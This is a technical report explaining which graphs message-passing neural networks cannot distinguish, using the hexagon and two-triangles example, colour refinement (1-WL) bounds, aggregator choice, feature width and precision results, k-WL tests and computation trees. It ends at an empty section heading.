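# Which graphs message-passing neural networks cannot tell apart, and what 3D geometry and auxiliary nodes change

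## What does it mean for a message-passing network to tell two graphs apart?

A graph neural network takes as input a graph, which is a collection of objects and a record of which ones are connected. Researchers use these networks to predict the properties of molecules, recommend products and forecast the weather. Most of them work by message passing. Each object starts with a list of numbers, and each layer updates an object's list using the lists of the objects connected to it. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017) set out this scheme as a common framework in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, after noticing that at least eight earlier models already fitted it.

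A message-passing network produces identical outputs for some pairs of different graphs, whatever the values of its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Two possible remedies are to give the nodes positions in 3D space and to add nodes that don't represent any object in the data. To judge either remedy, we need a precise definition of "telling apart."

### Graphs, features and relabelling

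A graph consists of nodes and edges that each join two nodes. In a graph of a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds. A node feature is a vector of numbers attached to a node, such as a code for the chemical element. An edge feature is attached to an edge, such as a code for a single or double bond. Gilmer and colleagues tested their networks on QM9, a dataset of about 134,000 small organic molecules, and some of their models also used the distance between two atoms as an edge feature. Two nodes are neighbours if an edge joins them, and the degree of a node is its number of neighbours.

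The features of a node's neighbours form a multiset, an unordered collection in which repeats count. In water, the oxygen atom has the neighbour multiset {H, H} and each hydrogen has {O}. An ordinary set would drop the second H, and a list would require choosing which H comes first.

A file that stores a graph lists its nodes in an arbitrary order. If one chemist stores water as O, H, H and another as H, O, H, their tables of connections look different, but renumbering the atoms in one table produces the other. Graphs that match in this way are isomorphic. *On the Expressive Power of Geometric Graph Neural Networks* (Joshi, Bodnar and colleagues, 2023) describes the isomorphism problem as determining whether two graphs are "the same, but drawn differently". Let $A$ be the adjacency matrix, which has a 1 wherever an edge joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere, and let $X$ hold each node's features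 in its own row. Relabelling the nodes with a permutation matrix $P$ turns $(A, X)$ into $(PAP^\top, PX)$. Each node keeps its features, so an oxygen can only match an oxygen.

### The update and the readout

Write $h_v^{(t)}$ for the feature of node $v$ after $t$ layers, with $h_v^{(0)}$ the input feature, $e_{uv}$ for the feature of the edge between $u$ and $v$, and $N(v)$ for the neighbours of $v$. One layer of a message-passing network computes

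$$h_v^{(t)} = U_t\Big(h_v^{(t-1)},\ \mathrm{AGG}_t\,\{\!\{\, M_t(h_v^{(t-1)}, h_u^{(t-1)}, e_{uv}) : u \in N(v) \,\}\!\}\Big).$$

The double braces mark a multiset. The function $M_t$ turns each neighbour's feature into a message, $\mathrm{AGG}_t$ combines the messages (usually by adding them up), and $U_t$ merges the result with the node's own old feature. After the last layer $T$, a readout $R$ turns all the node features into one output for the whole graph:

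$$h_G = R\big(\{\!\{\, h_v^{(T)} : v \in V \,\}\!\}\big).$$

The functions $M_t$, $U_t$ and $R$ contain the trainable weights. Every node uses the same functions, so one network can run on graphs of any size. After $T$ layers, a node's feature depends only on nodes at most $T$ steps away.

Both formulas take multisets as input so that the output doesn't depend on the order in which the nodes are listed. Six nodes can be listed in 720 orders, and a network whose output depended on the order could predict many different boiling points for one substance. *Quantum Graph Neural Networks* (Sharifi and Shirazi, 2026) gives a short proof that multisets prevent this. Relabelling the nodes doesn't change which ones are neighbours, so each node collects the same multiset of messages and computes the same new feature. The same holds at every later layer, so the readout receives the same multiset of node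 features and returns the same output.

Some networks lose more information than they have to at the aggregation step. The multisets {1, 1} and {1} have the same mean and the same maximum, but their sums are 2 and 1. Summing the raw features can fail too, since {1, 3} and {2, 2} both add up to 4. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018) proved in *How Powerful Are Graph Neural Networks?* that a sum can still capture the whole multiset if the network first transforms each feature suitably and the possible features form a countable collection. Giving each possible feature its own slot in a vector is enough, because adding the vectors then counts how often each feature occurs. A better aggregator can therefore repair some failures, but this report is about those that remain whichever aggregator is used.

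### What counts as distinguishing

An architecture distinguishes two graphs if at least one setting of its weights gives them different outputs. A trained network has only one setting, so it may give the same output for two graphs that its architecture can distinguish. *On the equivalence between graph isomorphism testing and function approximation with GNNs* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) applies this definition to any collection of functions that ignore node order, and allows a different function for each pair of graphs. *Theory of Graph Neural Networks* (Jegelka, 2022) uses a stricter notion, in which a class of networks decides a property, such as containing a triangle, only if a single function gives different outputs on any two graphs that differ in that property.

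A tie is a pair of non-isomorphic graphs that get equal outputs under every setting of the weights. Message-passing networks fail on a tie under both notions, and under the second they fail for any property on which the two graphs differ. Nobody can try every setting, but colour refinement, a procedure that uses no weights, determines which pairs are ties. For small examples, a direct argument is enough.

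### The hexagon and the two triangles

A six-node ring and a graph made of two separate three-node rings each have six nodes and six edges, and every node in both has degree two. Relabelling the nodes cannot turn one graph into the other, because only the first is connected. The first could represent the carbon skeleton of cyclohexane, and the second those of two cyclopropane molecules.

In a simple example, every node starts with the feature 1, and each update doubles a node's own feature and adds the features of its neighbours. This is a simplified version of the Graph Isomorphism Network of Xu and colleagues, which multiplies a node's own feature by $1 + \epsilon$, adds the sum of its neighbours' features, and passes the total through a small neural network. Here $\epsilon$ is 1 and the small network returns its input unchanged.

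In the hexagon, the first layer gives each node 2·1 + 1 + 1 = 4, and the second gives 2·4 + 4 + 4 = 16. In the triangles, each node also has two neighbours with feature 1, so the layers again give 4 and then 16. A readout that sums the node features returns 96 for both graphs.

Other weights change the value 96, but the two graphs still get equal values. If a node multiplies its own feature by $a$ and each neighbour's by $b$, two layers give every node $(a + 2b)^2$ and both graphs $6(a + 2b)^2$. The equality also holds for nonlinear updates. All twelve nodes start with the same feature and have two neighbours, so every node puts the same inputs into the same functions, and all twelve still agree after one layer. The same reasoning applies to each later layer, so however deep the network is, the readout receives six copies of the same vector from the hexagon as from the triangles. Sharifi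 and Shirazi use this pair to illustrate that message passing cannot separate any two graphs of the same size in which all nodes have the same degree, if the nodes start out alike.

The network can distinguish the hexagon from the path made by removing one of its edges. The path's two end nodes have only one neighbour each, so after one layer its features are 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 3, which add up to 22, while the hexagon's add up to 24.

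### Adding labels to the nodes

Atoms in a real molecule are rarely all alike, but giving the nodes different features does not always let the network tell the hexagon from the two triangles. If the nodes are labelled A, B, C, A, B, C around the hexagon and A, B, C around each triangle, then in both graphs every A has one B and one C as neighbours, every B has one A and one C, and every C has one A and one B.

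With A = 1, B = 2 and C = 4, the same update as before gives these numbers:

| Label | Input feature | Neighbours in the hexagon | Neighbours in the triangles | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | B, C | B, C | 8 | 36 |
| B | 2 | A, C | A, C | 9 | 37 |
| C | 4 | A, B | A, B | 11 | 39 |

Each label occurs twice in each graph, so both sums are 224, even though the three kinds of node stay distinct from one another throughout. In a triangle, A's neighbour B is joined to A's neighbour C. In the hexagon, B is joined to the other C, on the far side of the ring. But the two C's have the same feature, and nothing in the messages distinguishes them.

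Garg, Jegelka and Jaakkola (2020), in *Generalization and Representational Limits of Graph Neural Networks*, use this labelled pair (with the letters B, C and D) to prove that such networks fail. Their version also has edge features, but these depend only on the labels at the two ends of an edge. The features add nothing new, because both graphs contain two A–B edges, two B–C edges and two C–A edges.

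Some node labels let the network tell the hexagon from the two triangles. If we number the nodes 1 to 6 around the hexagon, and 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 6 in the triangles, node 1 has neighbours 2 and 6 in the hexagon but 2 and 3 in its triangle, and one layer with suitable weights separates the graphs. But the numbering is arbitrary, and a different numbering of the same graph may give a different output. Garg and colleagues examined a milder form of labelling, in which each node numbers only its own edges and each message carries the edge numbers. Whether the network can separate the hexagon from the triangles then depends on which numbering is used. Labels that come from the data, such as chemical elements, are not arbitrary in this way, but they may not differ enough to separate the graphs.

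### Positions, and features that turn with them

Molecules also have a shape, so they can be represented as geometric graphs, whose nodes have positions in space. A rigid motion moves every position $x$ to $Qx + t$, where the matrix $Q$ is a rotation or a reflection and the vector $t$ is a shift. *Improving fine-grained expressivity of graph neural networks* (Sverdlov, 2026) adopts the definition that two geometric graphs are the same if relabelling the nodes and applying a rigid motion turns one into the other. This definition treats mirror images as the same, although some applications need to distinguish them. A function $f$ is invariant if applying a motion $g$ to the input doesn't change the output, $f(g \cdot x) = f(x)$, and equivariant if the output moves with the input, $f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x)$.

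Suppose one atom is at (0, 0, 0) and its neighbour is at (3, 4, 0). The distance between them is 5, and the arrow from the first to the second is (3, 4, 0). A quarter turn about the third axis moves the neighbour to (−4, 3, 0). The distance is still 5, so distance is an invariant feature. The arrow makes the same quarter turn and becomes (−4, 3, 0), so it is an equivariant feature. Shifting both atoms by the same amount changes neither the distance nor the arrow. Physical quantities can also be invariant or equivariant, as Duval, Mathis and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Geometric GNNs for 3D Atomic Systems*. Rotating an isolated molecule leaves its potential energy unchanged but rotates the forces on its atoms.

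The terms "equivariant" and "invariant" also apply to relabelling a graph's nodes. Message passing is equivariant to relabelling because reordering the nodes reorders the list of node features in the same way. The readout is invariant because its output does not change.

The update equation can be used unchanged with distance as an edge feature $e_{uv}$. Whether distance separates the hexagon from the triangles depends on the positions of the twelve nodes in space.

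### What a tie costs

Suppose the task is to count triangles, of which the hexagon contains none and the other graph contains two. A network that cannot tell the graphs apart must return the same number $p$ for both, so its errors are $|p|$ and $|2 - p|$, and at least one of them is 1 or more. More data, longer training and extra layers do not lower that bound. Similarly, if only one of two molecules is toxic and the network cannot tell them apart, it will make the same prediction for both. Applying a more powerful model to the network's output does not help either because, as Sverdlov points out, once a representation maps two inputs to the same point, no later function can separate them.

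Standard message passing cannot tell the hexagon from the two triangles, so it cannot determine any property on which they differ. These properties include the lengths of the shortest and longest cycles, which are both six in the hexagon and three in the triangles. They also include the number of cycles and the number of connected pieces, which are both one in the hexagon and two in the triangles. The full list in Garg and colleagues also includes the diameter of a graph, the greatest number of steps between any two of its nodes.

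Chen and colleagues studied graphs of a fixed size with finitely many possible features. They proved that a class of networks that can approximate every function that ignores node order can also separate every pair of non-isomorphic graphs, and that the converse holds once the networks have a couple of additional ordinary neural-network layers. The first result follows because the function that is 1 on graphs isomorphic to $G_1$ and 0 on all others ignores node order, so the class can approximate it. An approximation to within 0.1 gives at least 0.9 on $G_1$ and at most 0.1 on any non-isomorphic $G_2$, which separates them. For the converse, suppose the class separates every non-isomorphic pair. One can then combine the separating functions into a detector for each graph, which is zero only on that graph and its relabellings. The additional layers can use these detectors to assign each graph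 whatever value the target function requires.

When two graphs do not tie, some choice of weights tells them apart, but training may not find it. The two outputs can also differ by too little to be useful, and part of Sverdlov's thesis concerns networks that keep the outputs for different graphs a controlled distance apart. Whether training on small graphs carries over to larger ones is a separate problem. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which training does carry over for some algorithms, including shortest paths from a single starting node, and proves that standard message-passing networks cannot learn a wide range of other algorithmic tasks.

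## How does colour refinement bound what these networks can separate?

A message-passing network cannot tell the hexagon from the two triangles because all twelve nodes have the same feature at every layer. In most graphs the nodes are less alike, so to extend the argument we need to know which nodes must still share a feature after each layer. Colour refinement finds them without using the network's weights. It gives each node a colour, which is a name for a class of nodes, and splits the classes round by round until they stop changing.

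### The algorithm

Nodes with the same input feature start with the same colour, so a graph without node features starts with only one. In each round, every node forms a pair from its own colour and the multiset of its neighbours' colours. Two nodes get the same new colour exactly when their pairs are equal:

$$c_v^{(t)} = \mathrm{HASH}\Big(c_v^{(t-1)},\ \{\!\{\, c_u^{(t-1)} : u \in N(v) \,\}\!\}\Big).$$

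HASH can be any injective function, meaning one that never gives two different inputs the same output.

The carbon skeleton of 2-methylpentane is a path a–b–c–d–e with a sixth node f attached to b. Each round in the table below uses new numbers for its colours.

| Node | Neighbours | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| b | a, c, f | 0 | 3 | 8 | 13 |
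| c | b, d | 0 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| d | c, e | 0 | 2 | 7 | 12 |
| e | d | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| f | b | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

After round 1, a node's colour records how many neighbours it has. In round 2, a and f both get the pair (1, {3}), but e gets (1, {2}), so its colour now differs from theirs. Nodes c and d also get different colours, because c is next to the branching node b and d is not. Round 3 changes the colour numbers but splits no class, so the procedure stops.

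Refinement can stop after the first round that splits no colour class. A node's old colour is part of its pair, so two nodes that have separated never merge again. A round that splits nothing therefore leaves the classes unchanged, and every later round will too. Each round that splits a class adds at least one colour, and a graph with $n$ nodes has at most $n$ colours, so at most $n - 1$ rounds can split a class. Kiefer and McKay constructed graphs that need all $n - 1$ rounds in *The Iteration Number of Colour Refinement* (2020).

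Nodes a and f end with the same colour, and swapping them leaves the graph unchanged. Equal final colours don't always indicate a symmetry, though. *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Neural* (Morris, Ritzert and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a graph made up of a triangle and a separate four-node ring. All seven nodes keep the same colour, although no symmetry maps a triangle node to a ring node.

To compare two graphs, one runs the procedure on both with the same HASH and counts the nodes of each colour after every round. Relabelling the nodes cannot change these counts, so if they ever differ, the graphs are not isomorphic. If they never differ, the graphs may or may not be isomorphic. For example, moving f from b to the middle node c turns the skeleton into that of 3-methylpentane. Both skeletons have three nodes with one neighbour, two with two and one with three, so their counts match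 after round 1. After round 2, the original skeleton has two nodes of colour 4 and one of colour 5, while the new one has one of colour 4 and two of colour 5. In the hexagon and the two triangles, all nodes share a single colour after every round, so the counts never differ.

Edge labels need one change. Instead of its neighbours' colours alone, each node collects pairs of an edge label and a neighbour's colour:

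$$c_v^{(t)} = \mathrm{HASH}\Big(c_v^{(t-1)},\ \{\!\{\, (e_{uv},\, c_u^{(t-1)}) : u \in N(v) \,\}\!\}\Big).$$

Colour refinement has to keep each edge label paired with the colour of the neighbour at the other end of that edge. For example, a carbon atom with a double bond to oxygen and a single bond to nitrogen has the same bond types and neighbouring elements as one with a single bond to oxygen and a double bond to nitrogen, so only the pairs distinguish them. *Graphtester* (2023) gives this version of colour refinement and shows that it is exactly as powerful as a Graph Isomorphism Network with edge features.

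Edge labels can separate the running example. If single and double bonds alternate around the hexagon, as in the usual drawing of benzene, every node has one single and one double bond. Bonds cannot alternate this way around a triangle, because it has an odd number of edges, so the first round of refinement separates the graphs.

Stephen Unger used colour refinement in 1964 in GIT, a program for testing whether two graphs are isomorphic. A year later H. L. Morgan described it in a chemistry journal as part of a method at the Chemical Abstracts Service for giving every chemical structure a unique computer-readable description. Boris Weisfeiler and Andrey Leman published a more powerful related method in 1968, and colour refinement is now often called 1-WL, after the one-dimensional case of their method.

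### Why no network separates more

If colour refinement starts from the same node features and edge labels that a message-passing network receives, then two nodes with the same colour after $t$ rounds have the same feature after $t$ layers. This holds for any such network with any weights, whether the nodes lie in one graph or in two. The proof is by induction on $t$.

For $t = 0$ the claim holds because nodes have the same starting colour only if they have the same input feature.

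Now suppose the claim holds for $t - 1$, and let $v$ and $w$ have the same colour after round $t$. Since HASH is injective, they had the same colour after round $t - 1$ and the same neighbour multiset in round $t$. By assumption, the equal colours give $h_v^{(t-1)} = h_w^{(t-1)}$. The equal multisets let us match the neighbours of $v$ one to one with those of $w$ so that partners have the same edge label and the same old colour, and therefore, by assumption, the same feature. Each neighbour of $v$ then sends the same message as its partner sends to $w$, because the inputs to $M_t$ are identical. So $\mathrm{AGG}_t$ receives the same multiset at both nodes, $U_t$ receives the same two inputs, and $h_v^{(t)} = h_w^{(t)}$.

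If colour refinement gives two graphs the same colour counts after $T$ rounds, we can match their nodes so that each pair shares a colour, and hence a feature. The readout then receives the same multiset of features from both graphs, so the network cannot tell them apart. Xu et al. and Morris et al. proved this bound independently.

The proof assumes only that all nodes share the functions $M_t$, $\mathrm{AGG}_t$, $U_t$ and the readout. The bound therefore holds however large or irregular these functions are, and even if they include attention, in which a node weights its neighbours according to their features. To get past the bound, a network needs an input that the starting colours lack, or messages that travel along something other than the original edges.

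The bound also applies layer by layer. The two methylpentane skeletons, each with six nodes, have the same colour counts after round 1, so no one-layer network can tell them apart.

### When a network separates as much

A particular network may separate fewer graphs than colour refinement does. Take the update from the hexagon example, in which each node doubles its own feature and adds those of its neighbours. After two layers, the nodes of 2-methylpentane have the features 11, 20, 17, 15, 10 and 11, and those of 3-methylpentane have 10, 16, 21, 16, 10 and 11. Colour refinement separates the two molecules, and their multisets of features also differ, but both multisets add up to 84, so a readout that sums the features gives the same output for both. A readout that sums the squares of the features separates them, with totals of 1,256 and 1,274.

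Xu and colleagues proved that a network with enough layers separates every pair of graphs that colour refinement separates, provided that its aggregation, update and readout are all injective. The proof reverses the earlier induction by showing that nodes with different colours have different features. Suppose this holds after $t - 1$ layers. If two nodes get different colours in round $t$, then their own colours or the multisets of their neighbours' colours differed in round $t - 1$. Their own features or the multisets of their neighbours' features therefore differed as well, so the injective aggregation and update give the two nodes different features after layer $t$. The injective readout then gives different outputs for graphs whose multisets of node colours differ.

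Morris and colleagues reached the same conclusion by choosing weights for a given graph so that a simple network with a summing aggregator gives two nodes the same feature exactly when they have the same colour. Grohe's *The Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2021) states the result as follows: some network distinguishes two nodes if and only if colour refinement gives them different colours. According to *Message-passing graph persistence* (2026), assuming injective functions is still the standard idealisation in this theory.

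### Sum, mean and maximum

Whether aggregation is injective depends on how the network combines the neighbours' features. The following example compares a carbon atom in acetylene, a carbon atom in ethylene and the middle carbon of propane, ignoring bond types. Each carbon neighbour has the feature (1, 0) and each hydrogen neighbour has (0, 1). The three common aggregators give these results.

| Atom | Neighbours | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
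|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon in acetylene | {C, H} | (1, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1, 1) |
| Carbon in ethylene | {C, H, H} | (1, 2) | (1/3, 2/3) | (1, 1) |
| Middle carbon in propane | {C, C, H, H} | (2, 2) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1, 1) |

Only the sum separates all three. The mean preserves only the proportions, which are the same in acetylene and propane, and the maximum preserves only which kinds are present. Xu and colleagues proved that, however the features are transformed first, the mean gives the same result for multisets with the same proportions, and the maximum gives the same result for those with the same distinct elements.

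Some transformations applied before the sum still fail to separate different multisets. For example, a single layer of the form ReLU($Wx$), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, turns a positive number $x$ into $x$ times ReLU($W$). The multisets {1, 3} and {2, 2}, which both sum to 4, therefore still have equal sums after the transformation, whatever $W$ is.

A node's own feature also has to stay distinguishable from those of its neighbours. If a network adds them all together, a carbon with one hydrogen neighbour gets the same sum as a hydrogen with one carbon neighbour. The factor $1 + \epsilon$ in the Graph Isomorphism Network prevents this, and any irrational $\epsilon$ works. In practice, the version with $\epsilon = 0$ fitted the training data equally well and scored slightly higher on test data.

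The choice of aggregator made a large difference on two of the nine datasets that Xu and colleagues used, both consisting of Reddit discussion graphs in which every node starts with the same feature. Averaging identical features gives the same feature, so a network that averages neighbours' features cannot detect how many neighbours a node has. Such networks scored 50.0% on the two-class dataset and 20.0% on the five-class one, the same as guessing, while the Graph Isomorphism Network with $\epsilon = 0$ scored 92.4% and 57.5%. No network had a higher training accuracy than a classifier based on the colour counts on any of the nine datasets.

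### How wide the features need to be

The table uses one slot per kind of neighbour, and colour refinement can produce as many colours as there are nodes. The construction of Morris and colleagues likewise needs feature vectors whose length grows in proportion to the number of nodes $n$, and its weights depend on the graph. Bravo, Kozachinskiy and Rojas (2024) point out in *On dimensionality of feature vectors in MPNNs* that it would use vectors of length 1,000 for a graph of 1,000 nodes. Vectors in the networks people use typically have a few hundred entries, whatever the size of the graph.

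Random weights sharply reduce the message length. *Exponentially Improving the Complexity of Simulating the Weisfeiler-Lehman Test* (Aamand, Chen and colleagues, 2022) constructs a network whose messages have on the order of $\log n$ bits. The network represents each colour by a string of random bits, and each node adds up its neighbours' strings position by position. If two nodes have different neighbour multisets, their sums differ at any given position with probability at least one half. With 30 independent positions, the chance that all the sums agree is less than one in 900 million. Storing that many random bits for every possible colour would take a large network, so the construction generates them from a short random seed. The same weights work for any input graph of a given size, with a small chance of error. Messages much shorter than this cannot work, since naming $n$ different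 colours takes $\log_2 n$ bits.

A single feature per node is enough if we count numbers instead of bits. Amir, Gortler and colleagues (2023) proved this in *Neural Injective Functions for Multisets, Measures and Graphs* for networks with an analytic, non-polynomial activation function. An activation function is the nonlinear function that a network applies after each weighted sum, and an analytic function equals its Taylor series near every point. The sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent qualify, but ReLU does not.

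Bravo and colleagues gave a shorter proof. It starts by encoding the node labels as square roots of different primes. These numbers are linearly independent over the rationals, meaning that a combination of them with rational coefficients is zero only if every coefficient is zero. A sum such as $2\sqrt{2} + \sqrt{3}$ therefore determines how many copies of each number went into it.

Each node then computes

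$$x_v = n \cdot h_v + \sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u.$$

In water, $n = 3$. If oxygen has the feature $\sqrt{2}$ and hydrogen has $\sqrt{3}$, the oxygen atom gets $3\sqrt{2} + 2\sqrt{3}$. Only a node's own feature can have a coefficient of $n$ or more, because no node has more than $n - 1$ neighbours. The coefficient 3 on $\sqrt{2}$ therefore identifies the atom as oxygen, and $2\sqrt{3}$ stands for its two hydrogen neighbours. Each hydrogen atom gets $3\sqrt{3} + \sqrt{2}$, which can be decoded in the same way.

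The new values $x_v$ distinguish the new colours but may no longer be linearly independent, and the next layer needs independence. The network restores it by applying the activation function $a$ to $\gamma x_v$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Bravo and colleagues proved that this works for all but countably many $\gamma$. If a linear combination of the new features with rational coefficients were zero for infinitely many $\gamma$ in that interval, it would be zero for every $\gamma$, because $a$ is analytic. Comparing Taylor coefficients shows that this is possible only if $a$ is a polynomial.

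### Why the activation function matters

If a network applies a function $f$ to each number in a multiset and adds up the results, the multisets $\{x - \delta, x + \delta\}$ and $\{x, x\}$ give the same total whenever the graph of $f$ is a straight line between $x - \delta$ and $x + \delta$. A finite ReLU network computes a function made of finitely many straight pieces, so it always gives some different multisets of real numbers the same total. Amir and colleagues proved that this also happens when the features are integers. When there are few possible features, a wide enough ReLU network can separate all the multisets.

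One experiment compared piecewise-linear and analytic activations on 600 graphs from a standard benchmark collection. With one feature per node, networks with ReLU failed to match colour refinement on 17 of the graphs, and networks with two other piecewise-linear activations failed on 7 each. With 100 features per node, the three piecewise-linear activations had one failure in total. Networks with the three analytic activations had no failures at any width tested.

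Analytic functions avoid exact ties, but some differences are very small. For a smooth $f$, the two totals above differ by about $f''(x)\,\delta^2$. When $\delta$ is 0.01, the gap is on the order of 0.0001, and rounding too coarsely will erase it. Amir and colleagues proved that no sum of this kind preserves distances between multisets to within a constant factor, whatever the choice of $f$. They gave no bound on how many bits of precision the single feature needs.

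Using a single feature also requires the inputs to come from a countable set, such as labels or integers. If the inputs are arbitrary vectors of $d$ real numbers and a multiset has at most $n$ elements, an injective sum needs at least $nd$ outputs, and $2nd + 1$ are enough. For up to four neighbours with three coordinates each, it needs at least 12 outputs, and 25 are enough.

Bravo and colleagues measured the precision experimentally. They drew 50 random values of $\gamma$ and tested every value on two collections of 300 random graphs, with 50 to 250 nodes each. About nine in ten of the values reproduced the colours on every graph in a collection. In a second experiment, with graphs of up to 3,000 nodes, the number of bits needed grew roughly like $\log n$. Carefully constructed graphs can be much harder than the random ones used in these experiments.

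### What one round costs with limited precision

Cui, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *How Hard Is It for Message-Passing GNNs to Simulate One Step*, asked how many layers a network needs to reproduce a single round. In their model, each message consists of $w$ numbers with $p$ bits each, so an edge carries at most $wp$ bits per layer. The network must use the same weights for every graph and never make an error, and it must choose its new colours from a limited set. For a graph with $m$ edges and diameter $D$, they proved that the number of layers $d$ must in the worst case satisfy

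$$d \geq \text{constant} \cdot \left(D + \frac{m}{wp}\right).$$

With a million edges and messages of 64 numbers at 32 bits each, $m/(wp)$ is about 488. The constant is unspecified, so this shows only the scale, but it is far more than the single layer that one round seems to require.

Collecting the neighbours' colours takes only one layer, but naming the result is difficult. With 10 colours, a node with three neighbours can have 2,200 different combinations of its own colour and the multiset of its neighbours' colours. A fixed rule that assigns only 10 names must give some different combinations the same name, and it fails on any graph where two such combinations occur. To avoid this, nodes in distant parts of the graph have to coordinate their names.

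The proof uses a known communication problem in which two people each hold a string of bits and must determine whether the strings are equal. If they can't use randomness and must always be right, they have to exchange roughly as many bits as one string contains. Cui and colleagues built graphs that encode the two strings in distant regions joined by a narrow connection, so a network that reproduces the round also solves the equality problem. Over $d$ layers, each edge in the connection carries at most $dwp$ bits in each direction, which gives the term $m/(wp)$. The term $D$ comes from the distance between the regions, since information moves only one step per layer.

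This bound and the one-feature theorem are compatible because they make different assumptions about the numbers. An exact real number can have infinitely many digits, so a single feature can give every possible pair its own value without any coordination between distant nodes. For example, if carbon is 1 and hydrogen is 10, the sum 21 means one carbon and two hydrogens, as long as no node has more than nine neighbours of one kind. With $n$ colours instead of two, the same method still uses one number per node, but that number has about $n$ digits in a base larger than the number of neighbours, so the number of bits grows with $n$ while the number of features stays at one.

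A network needs far fewer resources if rare errors are allowed. If it picks its naming rule at random, one layer is enough with at least $3n^2/(2q)$ colours available, where $q$ is the accepted probability of failure. For 1,000 nodes and a failure probability of 1%, that is 150 million colours, which fit in 28 bits. This may explain why so few bits were enough in the experiments of Bravo and colleagues, since a random $\gamma$ acts much like a random naming rule and the graphs were not designed to make it fail.

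One layer is also enough if the weights can depend on the graph, because one can then choose names that don't collide on it. But finding such weights by passing information along the edges can again require communication across the whole graph. Cui and colleagues leave open whether comparable lower bounds hold for typical real-world graphs.

### Colouring pairs and larger tuples

A stronger family of tests, k-WL, colours ordered $k$-tuples of nodes instead of single nodes. A tuple's starting colour records the features of its nodes, which of them are equal and which are joined by an edge. In each round, the test substitutes every node $w$ in the graph into each position of the tuple and lists the colours of the $k$ resulting tuples in order. The new colour combines the old one with the multiset of these lists, one for each $w$. For $k = 2$, this separates the hexagon from the triangles in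 one round, because the two ends of an edge have a common neighbour in a triangle but none in the hexagon. This version is known as "folklore" k-WL, and this report uses its numbering throughout. Many papers, including that of Morris and colleagues, instead collect a separate multiset for each position, which does not record which colours came from the same $w$. Under their numbering, 2-WL is only as strong as colour refinement, and for larger $k$ their k-WL is as strong as the folklore test for $k - 1$. *A Short Tutorial on the Weisfeiler-Lehman Test and Its Variants* (Huang and Villar, 2022) applies both versions of 2-WL to the hexagon and the triangles, and only the folklore version separates them. Each increase in $k$ separates more pairs of graphs, but the amount of computation rises quickly. For a graph of 1,000 nodes, folklore 2-WL colours a million pairs and examines a thousand substitutions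 for each of them in every round.

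## What does a node see when the computation is unfolded into a tree?

Colour refinement determines which nodes must share a feature, but the colours are arbitrary labels. A node's colour stands for its computation tree, which contains all the information that can reach the node in $t$ layers, arranged by the route it takes.

### Building the tree

The depth-0 tree of a node $v$ is a single point that carries the input feature $x_v$. The depth-$t$ tree has a root with the same feature and one branch for each neighbour $u$, and that branch is the depth-$(t-1)$ tree of $u$:

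$$T_0(v) = x_v, \qquad T_t(v) = \big(x_v,\ \{\!\!\{\, T_{t-1}(u) : u \in N(v) \,\}\!\!\}\big).$$

Jegelka defines the tree this way, and other authors call it an unfolding tree or an unrolling tree. If the graph's edges have features, each edge in the tree carries the feature of the corresponding graph edge.

Every point in the tree corresponds to a walk from $v$, a sequence of nodes in which each one is a neighbour of the one before. A walk may use the same node or edge many times. If we number the hexagon's nodes 1 to 6 in order and the nodes of one triangle 1 to 3, the trees of node 1 look like this:

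| Depth | Hexagon | Triangle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2, 6 | 2, 3 |
| 2 | 1, 3 below 2; 1, 5 below 6 | 1, 3 below 2; 1, 2 below 3 |
| 3 | 2, 6 below 1; 2, 4 below 3; 2, 6 below 1; 4, 6 below 5 | 2, 3 below 1; 1, 2 below 3; 2, 3 below 1; 1, 3 below 2 |

Node 1 appears twice at depth 2 of its own tree because a walk can return to the node it just left. In the first layer, node 2 receives the feature of node 1, and in the second layer it sends node 1 a message that depends on that feature. The update equation does not prevent this, so a node with $d$ neighbours always appears $d$ times at depth 2 of its own tree.

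The numbers are only for the reader, since all twelve nodes start with the same feature. Without them the two trees are identical, because every point above the bottom level has two branches. At depth 10 each tree has 1,024 points, although the hexagon has only six nodes and the triangle three. The network never has to build a tree this large, because it computes each node's feature once per layer and sends the result to all the node's neighbours.

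### Equal colours mean equal trees

Two rooted trees are isomorphic if their points can be matched one to one in a way that preserves the root, the branches and the labels. Two nodes have the same colour after $t$ rounds exactly when their depth-$t$ trees are isomorphic, whether the nodes are in the same graph or in different graphs. The proof is by induction on $t$.

At $t = 0$, both the colour and the tree record only the input feature. We then assume the claim holds for $t - 1$.

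Suppose $v$ and $w$ have the same colour after round $t$. Then they had the same colour in round $t - 1$, so their input features agree. Their neighbours can also be paired so that partners had the same colour in round $t - 1$, and by assumption partners have isomorphic depth-$(t-1)$ trees. These trees are the branches below $v$ and $w$, so the depth-$t$ trees of $v$ and $w$ are isomorphic.

Conversely, suppose the depth-$t$ trees are isomorphic. The isomorphism pairs the branches below the two roots, so by assumption $v$ and $w$ had the same multiset of neighbour colours in round $t - 1$. Removing the bottom level from both trees leaves the depth-$(t-1)$ trees, which are also isomorphic, so $v$ and $w$ had the same colour in that round. HASH therefore receives the same pair for both nodes and gives them the same new colour.

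In 2-methylpentane, drawn as the path a–b–c–d–e with f attached to b, nodes c and d have the same colour after round 1 but different colours after round 2. Their depth-1 trees both have a root with two points below it. At depth 2, the two points below c have three and two points below them, while those below d have two and one.

*On Local Limits of Sparse Random Graphs* (2025) omits HASH and uses the tree itself as the colour. However, *Universal covers, color refinement, and two-variable counting logic* (Krebs and Verbitsky, 2014) points out that a colour written out in full grows exponentially with the number of rounds, whereas renaming the colours after each round requires at most $2n$ names for two graphs of $n$ nodes each.

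The equivalence and the bound on message-passing networks together imply that a node's feature after $t$ layers can depend only on its depth-$t$ tree. If the network's functions are injective, nodes with different depth-$t$ trees get different features.

### What the tree leaves out

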